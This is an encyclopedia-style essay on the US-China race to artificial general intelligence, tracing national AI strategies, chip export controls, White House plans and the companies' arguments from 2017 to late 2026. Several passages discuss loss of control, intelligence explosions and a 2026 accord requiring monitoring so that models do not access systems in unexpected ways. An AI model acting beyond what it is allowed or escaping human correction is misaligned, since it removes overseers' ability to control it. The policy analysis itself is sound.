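# National AI strategies and the race to artificial general intelligence in 2025

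## What the AI race meant at the start of 2025

The AI race is the common name for the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. By January 2025 many American officials and company heads spoke of it as a contest with one winner, and a good number of them defined winning as being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. This view was fairly new. China's government had been competing in AI since 2017 under a plan that measured success largely by technology and industrial output. In 2023 the United States and China had both signed a declaration that treated the most advanced AI as a shared danger.

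### The vocabulary

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning chips and data centres. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while others keep the parameters private and sell access. Compute is what a government can most easily withhold from a rival, through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to named countries.

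"Diffusion" can mean the spread of AI into a country's own factories, hospitals and offices, or the spread of that country's chips, models and standards abroad. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, had the second in mind when he described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history critical of the race framing, includes the remark.

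Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. They also explain how AGI could lead to it. A system as good as a human researcher could help design its successor, the successor could do the same work better and faster, and repeating this process might produce superintelligence in a short time. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happened, a lead of a few months could become an enormous one, which largely explains why AGI became the milestone to reach first. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

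Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Official definitions set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, a temporary failure involving a single model would be enough.

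### A race without an agreed finish line

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a higher standard in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It described systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second requirement is close to what other writers call superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower standard, requiring an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

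These three definitions differ in substance. OpenAI's concerns work and requires autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economically valuable know-how and physical skills, and test ten mental abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 on their scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A system could therefore take over a great deal of paid work and still fail this test because it forgets, or pass it without the specialist skills that OpenAI's definition requires.

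A full score requires parity across all ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems tested in 2025 were not AGI by this standard. It also finds that the standard leaves open whether a system that performs well only when a person prompts it should count. Expert forecasts are also an uncertain guide. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that a few writers think AGI is already here.

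Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition of AGI because, under a clause in their contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traces the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would instead verify any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 the companies appeared to have abandoned the clause, despite having lawyers and a shared interest in clarity. Rival states have no such contract or panel, so either could declare victory on a definition that the other rejects.

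The usual Chinese term for AGI, as Transformer notes, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests broad usefulness more than a threshold to cross.

### How competition became a race to AGI

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to gain a first-mover advantage. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, and told officials to minimise risks and keep AI safe and controllable.

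China's ambition was plain, but it was not to build AGI in the later Silicon Valley sense. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) says that Chinese leaders of that period understood AI mainly through particular uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation. The plan still attracted money, and Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

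Americans became alarmed about Chinese AI in 2017, and companies began using that alarm for commercial ends the same year. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

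The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members, made the idea of an AI race official in its 2021 final report. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the United States "must win the AI competition" that was sharpening its rivalry with China. They described a contest of values as well as power, and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They asked for $40 billion for AI research. They also asked for perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. But they wanted to race "together with partners" on goals such as vaccines, and the commission held that the country could compete without ending joint AI research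 with China, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

The chip controls of October 7, 2022 were a harder measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says they covered advanced computing chips, items for Chinese supercomputers, equipment for making advanced chips, and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip plants. Officials cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses as their reasons, and did not mention AGI. But in a briefing summarised by Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau also linked the rules to the aim of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. That aim is about relative position, so it has no natural stopping point.

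It is harder to establish how much officials were already thinking about AGI in 2022. Transformer argues that AGI partly motivated the controls, and traces the work to a small group of officials, one of whom had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Public documents neither confirm this nor rule it out. There is better evidence for the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when more of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Beijing saw the controls as a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan judge that the controls had a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

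In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain the "DX" rating that secures national priority. The commission's key findings on China in the same chapter concern economic growth and military applications, and do not mention a Chinese AGI programme. When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one.

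### The summits and the idea of a shared danger

A second line of policy concerned safety. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes that phrase as its starting point. The signatories' concerns included misuse, cyberattacks and problems of control. On this view, a frontier model is hazardous whoever builds it, so a government has reason to want its rival's laboratories to be careful.

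The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of the evidence. Its first instalment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), found broad agreement among experts that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because they were not capable enough. The concern was about later systems, above all "agents" that plan and act by themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the main American developers and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would identify and limit severe risks from their models.

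This way of thinking treated competition as a cause of the danger. OpenAI's charter had warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and had committed the company to stop competing and start helping if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first. The full expert report, published in January 2025, also listed competitive pressure among the factors that might determine the risk of losing control of AI.

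### January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The companies presented it as a way to secure American leadership in AI, and OpenAI said it looked forward to building AGI. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI developers and sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

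The third event was the release of R1 on January 20 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou. R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and it reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Its results were close to those of o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day as investors questioned whether frontier AI needed so many expensive chips.

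R1 left policy arguments unsettled because each camp found support in it. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Randall Schriver, vice chair of the commission that had proposed the AGI programme, told Axios that the timing was helpful for an administration considering tighter export controls. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leadership seemed surprised by its own developers' success. It invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to put AI to use faster. Meanwhile, a weak economy threatened the funding for these efforts.

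The main documents and speeches of the year followed quickly.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13 | Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| January 20 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 21 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate |
| January 23 | Trump signs an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI |
| January 29 | Britain publishes the first full *International AI Safety Report* |
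| February 10–11 | Paris hosts the AI Action Summit; Vice President JD Vance speaks; the United States and Britain decline to sign the joint statement |
| April 9 | The European Commission presents its AI Continent Action Plan |
| April 25 | Xi Jinping leads a Politburo study session on AI |
| May 13 | The US Commerce Department announces that it will rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule on chip exports |
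| July 10 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| July 23 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, its strategy for "global dominance" in AI |
| July 26 | Premier Li Qiang speaks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai; China issues its Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| August 26 | China's State Council publishes its "AI+" plan for applying AI across the economy |
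| September 29 | California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety |
| October 22 | Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| December 8 | Trump says he will allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China |

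## The US government's case: win the race for technological dominance

In his first week back in office, President Trump gave David Sacks one instruction on AI, which Sacks later repeated as "the United States has to win the AI race". Over the next six months the administration explained what winning would mean, first in a speech by Vice President JD Vance in Paris and then in a national strategy. Its argument, which has little to do with AGI, is roughly that AI will reshape economic and military power, and that most of the gain will go to the country whose chips, models and software the rest of the world uses. In this view, American companies are ahead, so the government should remove rules that slow them, help them find land and electricity, and help them sell abroad.

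### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the first minute, he said his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He thought that gatherings on new technology tended to be too risk averse and that AI called for the opposite attitude.

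He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States would be the partner other countries chose. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. He also said AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

Vance made two arguments against regulation. The first was that rules protect dominant firms, because a large company can pay for compliance and a start-up often cannot. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which he said had driven some firms to block European users altogether. The second was that light regulation encourages growth. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with its unmatched investment in research, and expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend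 on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Vance also listed other American advantages, including chip design and leading algorithms, and did not separate their effect from that of light regulation.

Vance also told allies that America wanted to work with everyone in the room, but that it "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He promised to ensure that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and made there, though Taiwan still made most of the world's most advanced chips. The American Bazaar reported that he warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block such efforts. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

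### The Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its introduction was signed by Sacks, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Their central claim is that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will decide which standards the rest of the world uses, and will grow richer and militarily stronger as a result. "Ecosystem" here means chips, data centres, models and applications, along with everyone who builds on them.

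The three officials do not argue for that claim, though much of their case depends on it. The mechanism is probably the same as with computer operating systems. Programmers write for the hardware that most people own, buyers choose the hardware with the most software, and the seller's profits pay for the next generation. Formal standards then follow what people already use. A country also gains some influence over allies that depend on its technology, and its rivals have less. This is plausible, but the leading country would have to defend its position every year, whereas the space race, to which the officials compare this contest, had a clear, publicly visible end point.

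The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The first is mostly about removing obstacles. Federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review Federal Trade Commission cases opened under Biden, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. The government is to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Officials also want leading American open-weight models because these could become global standards, which would give them "geostrategic value". The White House calls slow adoption in the US, particularly in large, established organisations, the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI, and names healthcare as a slow adopter. On its summary page for *America's AI Action Plan*, it adds that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth".

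The second pillar is mostly about electricity. The officials say that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that "America's path to AI dominance" depends on changing this. They propose exempting many data centres from environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power stations running, and connecting new geothermal and nuclear plants. They also want more chip factories and electricians.

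Under the plan's third pillar, countries willing to join "America's AI alliance" would be able to buy complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards. The officials warn that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet this demand. The plan would also cut adversaries off from advanced compute. It proposes using location features on chips to detect smuggling, placing new controls on the component systems inside chipmaking machines, and imposing tariffs on allies that sell adversaries what the United States withholds.

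The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan. Eight months earlier, a congressional advisory commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the White House did not adopt the idea. A few of the plan's positions would fit a race to AGI: that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", that the government should fund research into new paradigms, and that intelligence agencies should collect information on foreign frontier projects. But the plan also names slow-moving hospitals as the bottleneck, which would be unlikely if the government expected AGI within a few years.

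The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, this time with scientific discovery as the goal. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission described an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific datasets, train AI models on them, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials.

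### Market share as the finish line

On June 10, six weeks before the plan came out, Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington that the country had to out-innovate its competitors, build the most AI infrastructure and assemble the largest ecosystem, MeriTalk reported. If American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, he said, "that means that we won". He said regulators in Washington liked to restrict and control, while Silicon Valley understood that a technology company wins by getting people to adopt its products. As an example of the wrong approach, he cited Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited chip exports around the world and which the Trump administration had just dropped.

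Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was blunter in September. "The metric is market share," he said in an interview recounted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He meant share of the whole stack of chips, models and applications, and he suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small units of text that models process. As Axios pointed out, nobody has a good way to count the tokens that run on Chinese systems, so the administration could not yet measure market share this way.

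In August Sacks had explained the reasoning behind this measure in a post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full. He wrote that the leading models clustered around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model had its own strengths. "Doomer" forecasts, by contrast, had assumed a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself, pull ahead of the others and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks argued that if this were happening, one company would be pulling away from the rest. He added that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and that AI was still "at zero" in setting its own objectives and needed people to prompt it and check its work.

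Sacks welcomed all this because five American companies were competing hard, which helped the country win, and no single entity held all the power. He thought the most likely dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined and used "Trust & Safety" as cover for censorship. The post also shows why market share mattered so much to him. If nobody can stay far ahead in capability, the lasting advantage has to come from adoption.

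Sacks's description fitted the middle of 2025 well enough, but his conclusion went further than the evidence. The theory of an intelligence explosion concerns systems that can do AI research about as well as people can, and the models of August 2025 could not. Believers and sceptics would both have expected models below that threshold to stay fairly close in ability. Several companies could also cross it at about the same time, which would keep their scores close while every system improved faster. Sacks did allow that the situation "could change". Krishnan was less guarded and wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* raised a different problem, which also applies to the market-share view. Early leaders in technology often lose to companies that do not exist yet, as the first search engines lost to Google.

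By January 2026, Sacks saw the main threat to victory as coming from inside the United States. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports that he warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a "fit of pessimism" could be a self-inflicted injury. He cited survey results in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. If the race is about adoption, as Sacks assumes, public distrust is a competitive weakness. His warning leaves open whether fewer rules or better ones would make people trust AI more.

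### Safety as reliability and security

The Action Plan covers safety in more depth than Vance's speech would suggest. The White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), ways to control AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make them fail. Universities and agencies would hold a hackathon to look for weaknesses.

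A second group of measures concerns dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is to work with developers to test frontier models for the ability to assist cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The officials argue that because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Although the plan is otherwise hostile to regulation, it would require any institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement because the officials did not want to rely on voluntary promises.

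The officials justify this work by saying that unpredictable models are hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake", and that understanding them better would let the country use AI to its fullest potential there. Safety in this sense is a condition of faster military adoption. In the testing programme, the officials treat danger as something that hostile people or states do with a model. They promise to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks" but do not discuss loss of control.

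Researchers who fear loss of control differ from the White House partly in motive, but they want much the same work on interpretability and control that the plan would fund. They would disagree with the White House about what to do if a more powerful model is ready before that work is finished, because the plan has no provision for waiting.

### What the chip sales showed

Decisions about chip exports are better evidence than speeches of what kind of race officials believe they are in, because those decisions cost somebody money. Suppose AGI is three years away and the first country to build it gains a lead that nobody can close. Each advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory in those three years then narrows the American lead when it matters most. Refusing to sell sends Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which spends the revenue on better chips, but most of the harm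 to the US from that would come after AGI is built.

If countries adopt AI over twenty years with no single decisive moment, a few more Chinese training runs in 2026 matter much less. But if US companies leave the Chinese market to Huawei, it could be selling chips to the rest of the world in the 2030s. On this view, it makes sense for US companies to sell chips to China, provided they are not the best ones.

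The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within four months. Nvidia had introduced the H20 in 2023 as a slowed-down version of its H100 so that it could keep selling to China under the Biden controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and its competitor AMD that they would need licences to export such chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this amounted to a ban, and Nvidia expected it to cost $5.5 billion. China had brought the company $17 billion in its previous financial year. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration reversed itself in July as part of a truce in its trade war with China. The reversal came about a week before the White House published a plan that called for denying compute to adversaries.

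In August the US government set an unusual condition, that Nvidia and AMD give it 15% of their revenue from these sales. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025) reports that Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. Fortune wrote that the deal turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". The deal had little effect at first. Nvidia told investors in late August, Fortune reported, that a few Chinese customers had licences, that its second-quarter results included no H20 sales to China, and that the government had not published a rule putting the 15% into effect.

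Trump went further on December 8, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's best line at the time. Trump said the deal excluded Blackwell chips and their planned successors.

Krishnan had defended such sales in September, in reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Krishnan argued that every chip Nvidia sells in China takes revenue from Huawei and slows its progress. Amodei made his objection in Krishnan's own terms, arguing that models are part of the stack too, and that American chips, even old ones, help Chinese companies make better models to compete with American ones. A government could therefore care only about market share and still refuse to sell.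 The choice depends on whether China gains more from the chips it can buy or from the sales its own chipmakers would otherwise have made. Beijing had just told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Axios suggested that Beijing had perhaps accepted Krishnan's argument, in which case the policy could work only as long as China agreed to keep buying.

Sacks's own goals also conflict here. In his June speech he wanted American technology to make up most of the world's compute and "a large compute differential" between the United States and China. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 60 in the United States and allied countries, all on American chips, and 40 in China, half on American chips and half on Chinese ones. American technology then accounts for 80% of the total, which is victory by Sacks's measure. If Washington stops chip sales to China and Chinese factories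 cannot replace the American chips, China falls to 20 units. The lead over China doubles from 20 units to 40, but the American share drops to 75%. If Huawei does replace the missing chips, the lead stays at 20 units and the American share drops to 60%, the outcome Krishnan feared.

The chip decisions are good evidence that the administration did not expect AGI soon, because it let companies sell, in return for a share of the proceeds, the input that a believer in an AGI race would guard most closely. The decisions are weaker evidence of a settled strategy to gain market share, since a trade truce influenced their timing and the government's cut took money from the companies it was trying to help. The administration also held back the Blackwell chips, which suggests that it still had some concern about preserving the compute gap.

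### The turn of 2026

The administration's dislike of oversight faced its hardest test in the spring of 2026, when officials considered Anthropic's Mythos model a national security risk because it was so good at finding ways to exploit software. Mythos was then available in preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The article also reported that officials were considering safety standards for new models, though the administration had scrapped Biden's testing requirement on Trump's first day.

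Before signing the order on June 2, Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed version set the period at 30 days, according to a comparison of the two texts in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

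Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a scheme in which officials develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to provide such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, whom the two sides select together. Under a clause in the order, none of this authorises mandatory licensing. The White House also insisted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, saying in a statement quoted by King & Spalding that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

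Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". To ensure compliance, the company shut them off for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the legal basis as national security export controls, the same kind of power that earlier governments had used to keep chips from China. The government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted at the time, so outsiders could not examine its reasons. The models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026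 Lawfare analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system.

The order is hard to reconcile with market share as the metric, because it cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else, and the Action Plan had hoped to win those customers over to American technology. It fits better with the plan's other promise, to keep advanced American technology from being misused or stolen. When the two goals conflicted, officials chose security and accepted a commercial loss. Krishnan left the White House at the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post reported that he gave no reason.

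The September measures again relied on persuasion. On September 29, after a run of safety failures at AI companies, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers" of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Anthropic's Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

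On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which his Action Plan had never used. The new term covers systems that already exist, from chatbots to weather models, so the change is weak evidence of whether he expects superintelligence in the technical sense.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and an independent board committee should aim to meet by the same date to review compliance.

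The purpose of the controls is new. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they are to "monitor the alignment of models" so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In the 2025 plan, the danger came mainly from people misusing a model or a model failing at its job. Officials are now concerned with a capable model doing something nobody asked for, which is much closer to loss of control.

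The administration's aim has hardly changed. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws still gave the goal as American "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The June 2026 order begins by attributing American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But officials have changed their view of what could endanger that leadership, and they now accept early access, outside auditors and, on one occasion, a forced withdrawal as ways of protecting it.

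It is doubtful that the new measures will restrain anyone much. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by December 31 and still release its next model before the auditor had reached any conclusion.

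## The AI companies' case: democracies must reach AGI first

David Sacks measured victory in market share partly because he thought no developer could stay far ahead of the others. Several of the companies building frontier models expected the opposite. They thought AI would soon be able to do AI research itself, and that whoever reached that point first might pull away from everyone else. Their argument runs roughly like this:

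1. AGI is likely within a few years.
2. It will give its holder great military and economic power.
3. Somebody will build it, whatever any one company or country decides.
4. It is better for democracies to have it first than for an authoritarian state.
5. So democracies should hurry, and should hold China back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached much the same conclusion more cautiously in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, and in an essay he wrote the week after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI used a shorter version in its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the Action Plan.

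### A forecast and a weapon

Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

His main evidence was scaling laws, the tendency of models to improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level, by his guess about fourfold a year, and companies spend the savings on stronger models. He thought DeepSeek roughly fit this trend, because its V3 model, on which R1 was built, came close to American models seven to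 ten months older and cost a good deal less. The difference, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected drop in cost.

Curves like these track test scores, and deciding which score amounts to being smarter than almost everyone is a separate judgement. Still, the forecast has held up better than its critics expected. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which puts his date about a year later than before.

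In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model for the power that AGI would bring. He recalls that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's military technology being 20 or 30 years ahead. He argues that a country with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar gap using billions of automated scientists, and that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He thinks the leading country could even disarm a nuclear power, for instance by using better sensors to find its submarines.

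In 2026, Amodei thought a three-year gap could produce a mismatch like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He and Aschenbrenner both assume that armies can turn an AI system's ideas into working weapons nearly as fast as the system produces them. Aschenbrenner admits "many frictions", but he doesn't estimate how long they would last.

### Why somebody will build it, and who should

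In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, but did not claim that China was already racing. He thought its best models were level with those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected rising AI revenues and capabilities to get the Party's attention, after which China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Huawei's AI chip gave perhaps a half to a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but a determined state could make up the difference by spending more. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that stealing the algorithms would be trivial, and that somebody could explain the essential recipe in an hour's phone call.

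Soon after R1 appeared, Amodei argued in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. That is a good objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't address stopping together. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead could be decisive, both sides would know that either could break an agreement with a secret crash programme and win everything.

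Aschenbrenner has a better reason than patriotism for preferring a democratic winner. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. A ruler with robot forces programmed to obey and AI to watch every citizen for dissent would not face that risk, and his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants power to stay with political systems that can correct their mistakes. He then lists what the Chinese government has done with the power it already has, including detaining a million Uyghurs.

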